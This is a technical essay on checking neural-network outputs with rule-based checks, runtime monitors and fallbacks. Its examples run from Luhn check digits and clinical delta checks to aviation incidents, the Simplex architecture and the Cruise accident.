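A payment card number can be checked much more thoroughly, because the last of its 16 digits is a check digit. The issuer calculates it from the other 15 with a formula that Hans Peter Luhn of IBM patented in 1960. The formula doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right. If doubling gives a two-digit number, the formula adds its digits together, so 6 becomes 12 and then 3. It then adds up the results and the digits it didn't double, and the issuer chooses the last digit to make this total a multiple of 10. The University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm* works through the number 4563 9601 2200 1999, whose total is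 70.

The check catches every single-digit error. In a position that the formula does not double, the digits 0 to 9 contribute 0 to 9 to the total. In a doubled position they contribute 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The ten contributions are all different in both cases, so changing one digit changes the total by between 1 and 9, and the new total cannot be a multiple of 10. But two errors can cancel. If a network reads the example as 4663 9501 2200 1999, misreading the 5 as a 6 adds 1, misreading the 6 as a 5 subtracts 1, and the total is still 70.

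If a network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all 16 digits correctly with probability 0.99^16 and gets exactly one wrong with probability 16 × 0.01 × 0.99^15.

| Digits wrong | Share of readings | Passes the Luhn check |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.1% | always |
| one | 13.8% | never |
| two or more | 1.1% | about one time in nine |

A reading with two wrong digits passes only if the second error exactly cancels the first, which one of the nine possible changes does. The check therefore catches about nine in ten readings with several errors and every reading with one. Accepted errors fall from 14.9% of readings to about 0.12%, or roughly one in 800. Coverage is 99.2%, and e(1 − c) = 14.9% × 0.8% also gives 0.12%. The drawback is that the check rejects 14.7% of readings, although all of these are wrong if the number on the card is valid.

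A better network gains more from the check than a worse one. At 99.9% accuracy per digit, 1.6% of readings are wrong, but only about one in 76,000 is both wrong and accepted. Reducing the per-digit error rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces missed errors by a factor of about 90, because an error gets through only if two digits in the same reading are wrong.

That gain depends on the errors being independent. If glare or a scratch tends to spoil neighbouring digits, more of the wrong readings contain several errors. If 14.9% of readings were still wrong but half of those had two errors, about 0.8% of all readings would be wrong and accepted, nearly seven times as many as with independent errors. Consistently misreading one digit as another can be worse. Reading a 3 as an 8 in an undoubled position adds 5 to the total, so if the network does this to two 3s on the same card, the total rises by 10 and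 the check passes every time.

Luhn designed the formula to catch human errors. In 1969 the mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff found that single wrong digits and swaps of two neighbouring digits make up nearly 90% of human typing errors, according to Scientific American's *The Math Trick Hidden in Your Credit Card Number*. The formula catches every such swap except those between 09 and 90. A network that reads a printed card is less likely to swap digits than to skip one or read one twice, which a rule requiring 16 digits would catch. So the formula may not catch the same share of a network's errors as it does of human ones.

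Suppose a network in a car reads a speed limit sign as 80 when it shows 30. A check digit would catch a single such confusion of a 3 with an 8 in a card number, but a speed limit sign has no check digit. Both values are legal speed limits, so a range check and a list of permitted limits both accept 80. A rate-of-change check doesn't help, because limits do jump from 30 to 80 where a town ends. These checks catch none of these misreadings, so each one is passed to the rules as a fact.

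Even though the same network could read both, a check catches misread card numbers more easily than misread speed signs because card numbers contain redundancy, meaning information that appears more than once in some form. Issuers include the last digit only so that a reader can test the others. Only one in ten of the possible 16-digit numbers satisfies the Luhn formula, so a random error usually produces an invalid number. A speed sign has no such digit, so a check has nothing to compare the network's output with. An engineer can add redundancy from outside, for example by comparing the sign with a map of speed limits, but the car will then raise a false alarm wherever the map is out of date.

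### What a tighter limit costs

A correct reading of a valid card number always passes the Luhn check, and a correct reading of a working gauge always falls within the dial's range, so neither check causes false alarms. Most other limits describe what usually happens, so they can reject correct readings. A limit of 1 bar per second let through the gauge reader's slip from 6.0 to 6.9 bar. A limit of 0.5 bar per second would have caught it, though it would still miss a slip of 0.4 bar. If opening a valve can raise the pressure by 0.8 bar in a second, the tighter limit rejects true readings when an operator most needs them.

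*TRIM* (2026) measured this trade-off for a monitor that looks for errors in a network that detects objects in three dimensions. The monitor itself learned from data, so it is not a hand-written check, but a threshold on its output works in the same way as a limit. The best version gave these results:

| Share of errors caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
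| 95% | 76% |

Every version the researchers tried had a false-alarm rate between 92% and 95% when set to catch 99% of the errors, which is close to rejecting everything.

Hospital laboratories have used rate-of-change limits since the 1970s. A "delta check" compares a patient's result with the same patient's previous one and holds back the new result if the change is too large. In *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021) used a year of inpatient results from a hospital in Barcelona to set limits for 19 quantities. For each quantity, 5% of the changes lay below the lower limit and 5% above the upper one. The limits were plus and minus 4% for sodium, which the body controls closely, and minus 37% and plus 68% for glucose. Each check therefore holds back about 10% of results, nearly all of them presumably correct.

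They then applied the limits to 43 laboratory reports known to be wrong. In 31 of these, fluid from a drip had contaminated the blood sample, and the other 12 carried the wrong patient's label. The best single quantity, potassium, caught 64% of the erroneous reports that included it, and the worst caught 12%. Glucose caught more of the contaminated samples than creatinine did (21 of 31, against 15), but fewer of the mislabelled ones (3 of 12, against 10). Together, potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin caught all 43.

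That perfect score probably overstates the true coverage. The 43 reports came from the laboratory's own plausibility control, in which staff had become suspicious and asked for a second sample, so errors that looked plausible to the staff never entered the test set. Combining checks also increases false alarms. If each of the five checks holds back 10% of correct results and the quantities vary independently, about 41% of correct reports trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.9^5). Related quantities tend to change together, so the real figure is probably lower, but it must be at least 10%.

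The share of alarms that point to a real error is ec / (ec + (1 − e)f), so it depends on how common errors are. With a coverage c of 60% and a false-alarm rate f of 10%, 40% of alarms are real if the error rate e is one in ten, but only 0.6% are if it is one in a thousand. This has already happened to delta checks. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, barcodes and automatic analysers have made sample mix-ups so rare that a delta alarm is now a poor sign of one, and the check is more useful for noticing real changes in a patient. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* advise laboratories to set delta checks only for suitable, frequently ordered tests. As a neural network improves, a smaller share of the alarms from a check on it will likewise be real, and people who have seen many false alarms may stop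 investigating them.

### Flight 903: real data outside the limits

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami, slowed too much after levelling off at 16,000 feet. The pilots had set the automatic throttle to hold 210 knots, but it was no longer engaged. By the time they pushed the throttles forward, the speed had dropped to about 170 knots. The stall warning sounded, and the aircraft rolled steeply to both sides and lost more than 3,000 feet. One passenger suffered a serious injury.

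During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two or three seconds and showed only a white diagonal line. The first officer said that this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". The pilots still had the standby instruments for attitude, speed and altitude. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains that the computers that draw the displays also check how fast the flight data change. If the roll angle changes by more than 40 degrees per second, for example, the computer resets and tests itself for several seconds to find out whether the data are unreliable. Flight 903 was rolling that fast, so the check removed accurate data from the screens.

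Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, a paper mainly about bounding the failure rate of a whole system, point out that the monitor on Flight 903 worked as specified and that the mistake was in its rule. The designers wanted to detect faulty data and treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign of faulty data, but an aircraft out of control can also roll that fast. A formal proof that the code implemented this limit would not have helped the pilots. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding near-perfect software for a monitor whose rule is a poor indicator of the event it is meant to detect.

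The limit of 40 degrees per second probably looked safe because airliners do not roll that fast in normal flight, but the displays matter most when flight is not normal. A roll-rate limit alone cannot distinguish a violent roll from a corrupted signal. Comparing two independent attitude sensors might have done so, since a real roll would appear in both. The NTSB asked for new software that would not reset during an upset, and for a warning to pilots in the meantime.

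Engineers can also weaken a check too much when trying to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005, on a flight from Hong Kong to London, because the tanks feeding them had run dry. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer that controlled the pumping could not transmit its commands. A separate device measured the fuel levels and generated a warning when they fell too low. The aircraft's warning computer ignored this warning unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not count them as failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this condition was probably meant to avoid false alarms. They would have preferred to monitor how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which is directly tied to safety. Doing so could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight.

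### Learmonth: a filter that let spikes through

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending spikes, brief false values mixed in with correct ones. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

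The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the dive to the filter that was supposed to remove such spikes. To prevent a stall, the computers lowered the nose if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. Three air data units each supplied a value for this angle, and the computers compared the values 25 times a second. If one value differed from the median by more than a set amount for over a second, the computers ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.

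For most quantities the computers used the median, which one wild value cannot move far. This didn't work for the angle of attack because two of the three sensors sat close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the median would then be wrong even if the left sensor was correct. The computers therefore used the average of units 1 and 2, with a limit on how fast it could change. If either unit strayed too far from the median, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next average, whatever its value, without applying the rate limit or comparing it with the median.

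Airbus reconstructed the first dive in a simulator using these figures:

| Time since the first spike began | Event | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Unit 1 jumps away from the median | 2.3° (held) |
| less than 1 s | The spike ends, too soon for the computers to reject unit 1 | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | The hold ends during a second spike of 50.6° | 26° (average of 50.6° and 2.3°) |
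| afterwards | The second spike ends and the rate limit applies again | falls gradually from 26° |

In the last row, the rate limit made the problem worse. It was meant to keep a sudden false value from having much effect, but once a false value got in, it also slowed the return to the true one.

An earlier version of the filter rejected the correct left-hand sensor during a test flight in December 1991 because both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong, so Airbus redesigned it and added the 1.2-second hold. Its engineers considered steadily drifting values and spikes from a single unit, and concluded that no failure of one unit could defeat the new version. They knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but they had seen only a few on any single flight, and the unit manufacturer's list of possible failures did not include repeated spikes.

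The filter failed on one pattern, two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, which nobody had thought to try. Engineers had reviewed, simulated and flight-tested the filter, and the ATSB called it "generally very effective". The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours, which was within what the certification rules allowed for an event of this severity. A network that reads an instrument under a flickering light could also produce errors in bursts, so an engineer who tests a filter only on isolated errors may miss a similar failure.

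The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the repair. Airbus removed the hold and added further comparisons between the three values. The new software also checks for a unit whose values oscillate and, if it finds one, ignores that unit for the rest of the flight.

### A monitor for a pedestrian detector

The aircraft checks worked on sensor data. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) applies a similar idea to a neural network. Its framework, FAME, translates a safety requirement into a formula and automatically generates a small program that tests the formula while the system runs. FAME is meant to catch what the paper calls silent failures, which are confident, wrong outputs that trigger no error message.

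In the trial, a network called YOLOv4 was used to detect pedestrians in images from a car's camera in CARLA, a driving simulator. Any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead had to be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while it stayed in that zone. Yang and Wang wrote this requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for describing how quantities change over time. The resulting monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network.

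The test covered 200 scenarios. In 100 ordinary ones, with clear visibility and normal traffic, the monitor raised no false alarms, though with only 100 runs the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence. The other 100 had rain, fog, glare or pedestrians partly hidden behind street furniture. The network violated the requirement in 31 of them, and the monitor caught 29, or 93.5%. With only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, at about 79% to 99%.

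In one case, low sun saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor tracked objects over time, so it detected that a pedestrian close to the car had vanished without leaving the zone. The earlier frames provided the redundancy here, and the software in the Tempe car discarded such frames whenever an object's class changed. In another case, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the network's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The network never quite lost the pedestrian, so this alarm signaled an unsteady detection more than a wrong one.

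The 93.5% coverage applies only to violations of one rule, because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure only when the network's output did not satisfy the requirement that the monitor tested. They did not count other kinds of errors, such as placing a pedestrian in the wrong lane. The figure also comes from one network in one simulator, as they acknowledge.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule covered only objects classified as pedestrians, so it never applied. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. That rule is easy to test in a simulator, where every object's true identity is available, but on a road the monitor has only the network's label. A rule for the road has to use something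 else the car can measure. For example, a rule that statues do not move would catch a mislabelled pedestrian who is walking but miss one who is standing at the kerb.

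## What the system does when a check fails

In Yang and Wang's driving simulator, the monitor raised an alarm when low sun kept the network from detecting a pedestrian. An alarm alone doesn't slow the car, so the rule layer also needs a fallback. Engineers have four main options.

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | A system that can manage without the answer for a while | The rules treat the missing answer as good news |
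| Repair the answer | Enough information to single out the right answer | The repaired answer satisfies the rules but is false |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A state from which the simple controller can still recover | The switch comes too late |
| Hand over to a person | Time, attention and the relevant facts | The person is not watching or cannot catch up |

### Doing without the answer

Withholding suits systems that can wait. If the figures on an invoice don't add up, the program can leave it unpaid until someone looks at it, usually with little harm. A pressure reading is more urgent. In the gauge example, the fallback holds the last accepted value of 6.0 bar while the true pressure may be rising by up to 1 bar per second. After two seconds the pressure could have reached 8 bar, the level above which the program should advise stopping the pump. If the last accepted value was 7.8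 bar, the pressure could reach that level in 0.2 seconds, less than the time between two pictures. A hold therefore needs a time limit that depends on the held value, and an action for when the limit runs out, such as stopping the pump.

Many rule languages treat a missing fact as false. A rule such as "if no pedestrian is ahead, keep going" therefore fires when the checker withholds the label "pedestrian" because of low confidence. To prevent this, the code connecting the network to the rules has to add a fact such as "the camera's answer is missing", and engineers have to write rules that use it.

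Withheld answers also tend to come in groups, because steam, glare or darkness can spoil every picture for an hour. They may be missing when they are needed most, as happened when the displays on Flight 903 went blank. If steam hides the dial mainly when the pressure is high, the remaining readings will make the tank look safer than it is.

### Repairing the answer

The rule layer can replace a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one instead of rejecting it. This is easy for a single number, but the result can be worse than no answer. When the gauge reader outputs 60 bar for a true pressure of 6.0, the nearest value on the dial is 10. The pump rule then advises stopping a pump that is working normally. The operator sees 10.0 bar, which looks much more believable than 60.

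Engineers can also build the constraint into the network's last layer. For the gauge, that layer can squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1 and multiply it by 10, so the network can never output 60. For a rule of the form "if A then B", the layer can give label B the larger of the two labels' scores, so B passes the threshold whenever A does. The rule then holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. However, a range check on such a network can never fail. An error that used to come out as 60 might now come out as 9.9, which removes the checker's best sign that something went wrong. One remedy is to record how far the constraint moved the output and treat a large move as a failed check.

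Correcting an error takes more redundancy than detecting one. When a 16-digit card number fails the Luhn check, each digit can be changed to exactly one other value that makes the number pass. That gives 16 possible single-digit corrections, and the check provides no basis for choosing among them. The network's confidence can help, since a digit read with 60% confidence is a better candidate for change than one read with 99.9%.

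Suppose the network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, as before, and when it misreads a single digit, that digit is the least confident one 95% of the time. If the program responds to a failed check by changing the least confident digit so that the check passes, it no longer rejects any card. But it gets 5% of the single-error readings wrong, and changing one digit can't correct a reading with two errors. The share of readings that are wrong but accepted rises roughly 15-fold, from 0.12% to about 1.8%.

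### Driving videos with 243 requirements

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) measured how often detectors break logical rules and how much it helps to repair their output. They used 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which people had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights. Each box has labels, from a list of 41, for the kind of object, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers wrote 243 requirements by hand and kept only those that the human labels always satisfied. Most forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green on the same traffic light. Others require one of several labels, such as the rule that anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist.

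Six detectors, all advanced for their time, broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions, and in up to 99% at the highest confidence threshold. (*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) gives the lowest figure as 89%.) A typical prediction broke about two. Many of these violations may come from missing labels rather than contradictions such as a light that is both red and green. A prediction with no labels breaks two requirements, because every box must contain some kind of object and everything except a traffic light must have a location. However, all six detectors sometimes predicted red and green together.

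The researchers first repaired each forbidden prediction by changing as few labels as possible. Finding the smallest change can be very slow for some sets of rules, but for these 243 rules a standard solver took about a millisecond at most. The repaired predictions always satisfied the requirements, but accuracy fell for every detector, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The measure was mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false detections. One likely reason for the drop is that the repair ignores the detector's scores. If a detector gives red a score of 0.9 and green a score of 0.55, deleting either one counts as a single change, so the repair may delete red.

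They then gave each change a penalty, which was higher for labels that the detector usually got right and for scores far from the opposite answer. Deleting red now usually carries a higher penalty than deleting green. This repair never lowered accuracy, but raised it by less than 0.2 points.

Training improved accuracy more than repair did. Adding a penalty for breaking the requirements during training raised one detector's accuracy from 30.78 to 31.78. Repairing its outputs as well raised it to 31.81, the best result in the study. The penalty did not significantly reduce violations, so only the repair guaranteed that the outputs met the requirements. Across the six detectors, the best combination of penalty and repair raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

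A score of 31.81 is still low, even though every prediction behind it satisfies all 243 requirements. With 41 labels there are about 2.2 trillion possible combinations. The requirements permit 4,985,868 of these, or about one in 440,000, but only one of the permitted combinations is correct for each box.

### Right totals from wrong digits

An answer can also satisfy the rules when the steps behind it are wrong. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, a rule adds them, and the training data contain only the totals. If the pictures show a 1 and a 4 but the network reads them as 2 and 3, the total is still 5. The training program measures no error, so it does not correct the misreading.

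*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a shortcut as a case where a model fits the training labels as well as any model could, but its intermediate concepts are not the true ones. Adding more pairs of 1 and 4 to the training data would not help, but adding a pair of 1s with a total of 2 would, because a network that reads 1 as 2 would get 4.

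Engineers can sometimes test in advance whether a set of rules allows a shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) does this with a solver that lists every reading the rules allow. In one example, four kinds of picture stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The first and fourth must add up to 3, and so must the second and third. Eight readings satisfy both rules, including one that swaps 1 and 2. Labelling the first picture as 0 leaves two readings, and also labelling the second as 1 leaves only the correct one.

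Even when rules link all the pictures, the network can satisfy them while misreading the digits. If three pictures stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each digit must be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2, the network can shift every digit by one and still satisfy the rules. Takemura and his colleagues also prove that deciding whether a rule set allows only the intended reading is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large rule set.

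Networks can learn badly from rules alone, but a few labelled examples may fix this. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sums, and left out many of the possible pairs. With four existing methods of combining networks and rules, the networks identified 3% to 13% of the digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. When the researchers labelled one picture of each digit and had the network classify new pictures by their similarity to the labelled ones, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%.

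Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, got a similar result with a method that needs less redesign for each task. For a total of 10, their program lists the nine digit pairs that fit, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. During training it gives the most weight to the pairs whose digits best match the labelled pictures. Accuracy on individual digits was 96%, compared with 27% for a method that searched the permitted pairs without labelled pictures. In a task with small sudoku boards, it was 99%, compared with 32%.

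The gains were much smaller on real driving scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images with the reasons for a car's actions. The network's score for identifying those reasons rose from 0.08 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect, but results varied by about 0.15 between runs, so the improvement is uncertain. A single example is more informative for handwritten digits, which look alike within each class, than for pedestrians, whose appearance varies much more.

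Marconato and his colleagues give a driving example of a shortcut. A car that has learned only that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light can confuse the two without making a wrong decision. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could take a pedestrian for a red light and keep driving. The researchers add that shortcuts do no harm where only the final answer matters and the rules stay the same.

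*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out an even simpler loophole in rules of the form "if P then Q", which a network can satisfy by always answering "not P". The detector in Yang and Wang's trial got past its monitor in a similar way by labelling pedestrians as statues, although it had not learned to do this from the rule.

Small, separately tested networks largely avoid this problem because engineers train each one on labelled examples of its own task. Engineers could reintroduce it by retraining the networks to trigger fewer failed checks. The same ambiguity affects repair. If the program is given a total of 5 and the network reads 1 and 3, the program can correct the sum by changing either number, giving 1 and 4 or 2 and 3.

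### Switching to a simpler controller

For a machine that moves, the fallback can be another controller. Researchers proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 for testing new controllers safely on dangerous equipment. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers understand it and can verify it. A monitor watches the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. The monitor doesn't need to check whether the network's last output was correct.

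The switch has to happen early. A vehicle that moves at speed v, starts braking after a delay t and slows down at a rate a travels a distance of

v × t + v² / (2a)

before it stops. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², that is 2.55 metres from 3 m/s but only 0.35 metres from 1 m/s. The monitor has to act while the free distance ahead is still longer than this, when the vehicle may seem to be doing nothing wrong. Uber's software in Tempe began to act only after that point.

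Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built two such systems in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. One balances a pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a horizontal arm driven by a motor. Its advanced controller is a network with 769 adjustable numbers, trained in simulation. The simple controller multiplies the errors in two angles and two speeds by fixed numbers to get the motor command.

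The monitor combines the same four errors into one instability index. The index is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the researchers calculated the simple controller could recover. If the index goes above 1, the simple controller takes over, and the network gets control back only when the index has fallen below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the system from switching rapidly back and forth. When the researchers gave the rod a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control.

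A late response from the network also counts as a failure. The system needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98 milliseconds. Computing the index took less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

The guarantee depends on the calculated region, which is estimated from a mathematical model of the pendulum. The researchers tested this estimate by simulating starting points along the region's edge and varying the model's parameters by 5%. The simple controller recovered from all of them, though they acknowledge that sampling can't prove it always will. A stricter monitor would also predict the next state, because one bad command could throw the rod out of the region before the next check. The researchers left this out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious, and they say the problem never occurred in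 their experiments. They don't report how many pushes they tried, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how often it fails.

Their other system is a wheeled rover that drives along a corridor about 20 metres long. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and on each side ten times a second. A network with two layers of 100 units turns the three distances into a speed and a turning rate. Calculating a recoverable region would be difficult here, so the researchers defined three zones by distance. The safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone it stops the rover, and a person has to confirm before the network can drive again.

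| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Drive straight at an obstacle at nearly the top speed of 3 m/s | The speed limits slowed the rover and it stopped without a collision |
| Throw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover | The stop command came within 0.1 seconds |
| Double the network's output to imitate an attack | The rover finished the course, with its speed limited in several places |

The side zones were smaller than the front ones, because larger zones in a corridor two metres wide would have caused many needless stops. The researchers argue that the smaller zones are enough because the network can't command more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that limit, and one successful run at up to 2 m/s is weak evidence that the zones are wide enough without it.

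The simple controller also has to keep working when the network's software crashes or someone breaks into it. Nesti's team ran the network and the simple controller on the same chip but in separate virtual machines. The simple controller's virtual machine also ran the monitor and had no internet access. Three of the seven researchers have a financial stake in the company that makes the software separating the virtual machines.

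Simplex works only where the monitor can measure the machine's state without the network, and where some simple action can return the machine to safety. Programs that read documents or advise doctors usually have no such action, so when a check fails they are limited to the other three responses. The switch would also fail if the checker received bad measurements, since the rover can't stop for a wall that the scanner misses.

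### Handing over to a person

A hand-over to an operator is much safer if the system first reaches a state it can maintain. The rover is already standing still when it hands over, so it can wait as long as its operator needs. The test car in Tempe was still moving when it needed its operator to take over, and its alert came too late to help. The system also needs a default for when nobody answers. For the gauge, the program could stop the pump if no operator responds within a minute, or sooner if the last accepted pressure was high.

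The person also needs better information than the network had. An operator who gets the photograph of the dial can read it independently. An operator who sees only the rejected value of 60 bar may guess 6.0, which would be right if the network missed a decimal point but wrong for other errors. Showing the network's best guess next to the photograph saves time, but a busy operator may confirm it even when it is wrong.

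Handling rejected readings can take a lot of work even when every alarm is real, and false alarms add to it. If a company reads 10,000 card numbers a day with 99% accuracy per digit, the Luhn check rejects about 1,470 of them. At 20 seconds each, retyping them takes about eight hours, a full day's work for one person. At 99.9% accuracy per digit, it takes less than an hour. The retyped numbers should go through the same check.

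### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over out of traffic. It dragged her underneath it for about 6 metres (20 feet), reaching roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

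Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor bump from the side, since a stopped car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. The fallback worked as intended for that kind of collision, but the system selected it because of a wrong diagnosis. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision.

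A designer can allow for a wrong diagnosis by comparing what each response would do if the diagnosis were false.

| What really happened | Stay still | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Another car scraped the side | Blocks a lane | Clears the lane |
| A person is under the car | Adds no injury from movement | Drags the person |

If dragging someone does 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a lane, pulling over is the better choice only when the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 1,000. A side-impact label from the collision software would have to be extremely reliable to justify pulling over. But always stopping in place would fail too, because a car on a railway crossing has to move. The system therefore needs some diagnosis of the collision, and it should require the strongest evidence for the response with the worst possible outcome. For example, before moving, the car could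 look for a person with a sensor underneath it or ask a remote operator to check the cameras.

### Keeping AI out of the safety path

All of this assumes that a wrong output from the network could be dangerous. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, presented at the European safety conference ESREL, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that engineers can often avoid that situation. They mainly consider machines and industrial plants. They say developers should first ask what they want the AI for, because the answer is usually better performance, and conventional equipment can often provide the safety.

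A nuclear power plant, for example, has a trip system that shuts down the reactor independently of the normal controls. If an AI running the normal controls behaves badly, the trip system still acts. The unnecessary shutdown costs money but harms nobody. To reduce such shutdowns, Winther and Fredriksen add a monitor that returns control to the old controller when the AI drives the plant towards a limit. A failure of this monitor affects reliability, not safety, because the trip system still protects the plant. The only new evidence the safety argument needs is that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the trip system.

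Many machines have no separate trip system, and the ordinary control software keeps them safe. An AI upgrade then turns into the Simplex design, and engineers have to show three things:

- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the machine reaches an unsafe state.
- The old controller can keep the machine safe from that point.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

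Winther and Fredriksen think this is workable in many cases but prefer a separate safety system. They say the choice depends on how fast the machine can change state. A chemical tank that heats up over ten minutes leaves plenty of time to switch, but a car close to a pedestrian leaves almost none.

A monitor that tests the AI's outputs rejects every output that breaks its rules, even those better than anything the old controller would do. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that this limits how smart the AI can be. A monitor that tests the machine's state leaves the AI more freedom because it steps in only near the limit, but it works only where the state changes slowly enough. An AI that often comes near the limit also triggers more stops. However, because the safety argument treats the AI as a black box, engineers can use a large model or let it keep learning during operation without verifying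 it again.

Winther and Fredriksen's example of a car shows where the approach gets difficult. They suggest that AI could run the adaptive cruise control while radar or laser scanners and simple rules prevent collisions. Lane keeping could follow a cable buried in the road. But few roads have such a cable, and simple collision rules have to distinguish a person from a parked car or a harmless echo without braking for everything. Concern about such false alarms led Uber to delay emergency braking. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that AI is sometimes the only realistic option in autonomous driving. A simple system can stop a car for anything solid in its lane, but it will make many needless stops. Predicting that someone on the pavement is about to step into the road takes the kind of perception the network was meant to provide.

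## Gaps, contradictions and firing order in rule bases

Most of the rule sets so far have been small enough for an engineer to check by reading. An expert system may hold hundreds of rules, and nobody can tell by reading them how they will interact. Even if every fact it receives is true, such a rule base can contradict itself, reach no conclusion, or give a different answer after someone reorders the rules in the file.

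### Four rules for a car

An inference engine lists every rule whose conditions match the current facts, chooses one, fires it and adds the conclusion to the facts. It repeats this cycle until the list is empty. Engines normally fire a rule only once on the same facts, because otherwise the first match could fire forever.

Suppose a car has these four rules:

1. If a stop sign is less than 30 metres ahead, the car must stop.
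2. If a traffic light ahead is red, the car must stop.
3. If the car must stop and its speed is above 40 km/h, brake hard.
4. If a vehicle is less than 10 metres behind, do not brake hard.

The car is travelling at 50 km/h. Its networks have correctly detected a stop sign 25 metres ahead and a van 5 metres behind.

| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule the engine fires | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 | the car must stop |
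| 2 | 3 and 4 | 3 | brake hard |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | do not brake hard |

The facts now include both "brake hard" and "do not brake hard", but the glue logic can send only one command to the brakes. If it sends the latest one, the car brakes gently. If the engine had fired rule 4 first, the latest command would have been to brake hard. Stopping from 50 km/h in 25 metres takes a deceleration of about 3.9 m/s². At a gentle 2 m/s², the car needs 48 metres and stops 23 metres past the sign, so the firing order determines whether it enters the junction.

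Each rule is sensible on its own, so deleting either would be a mistake. The usual fix is to give one rule priority, but neither should always have it. If a lorry is crossing the junction, the car should brake hard and risk a collision with the van. If the junction is empty, rolling past the sign may be safer. Neither rule checks for crossing traffic, so the rule writers would have to add that condition to both.

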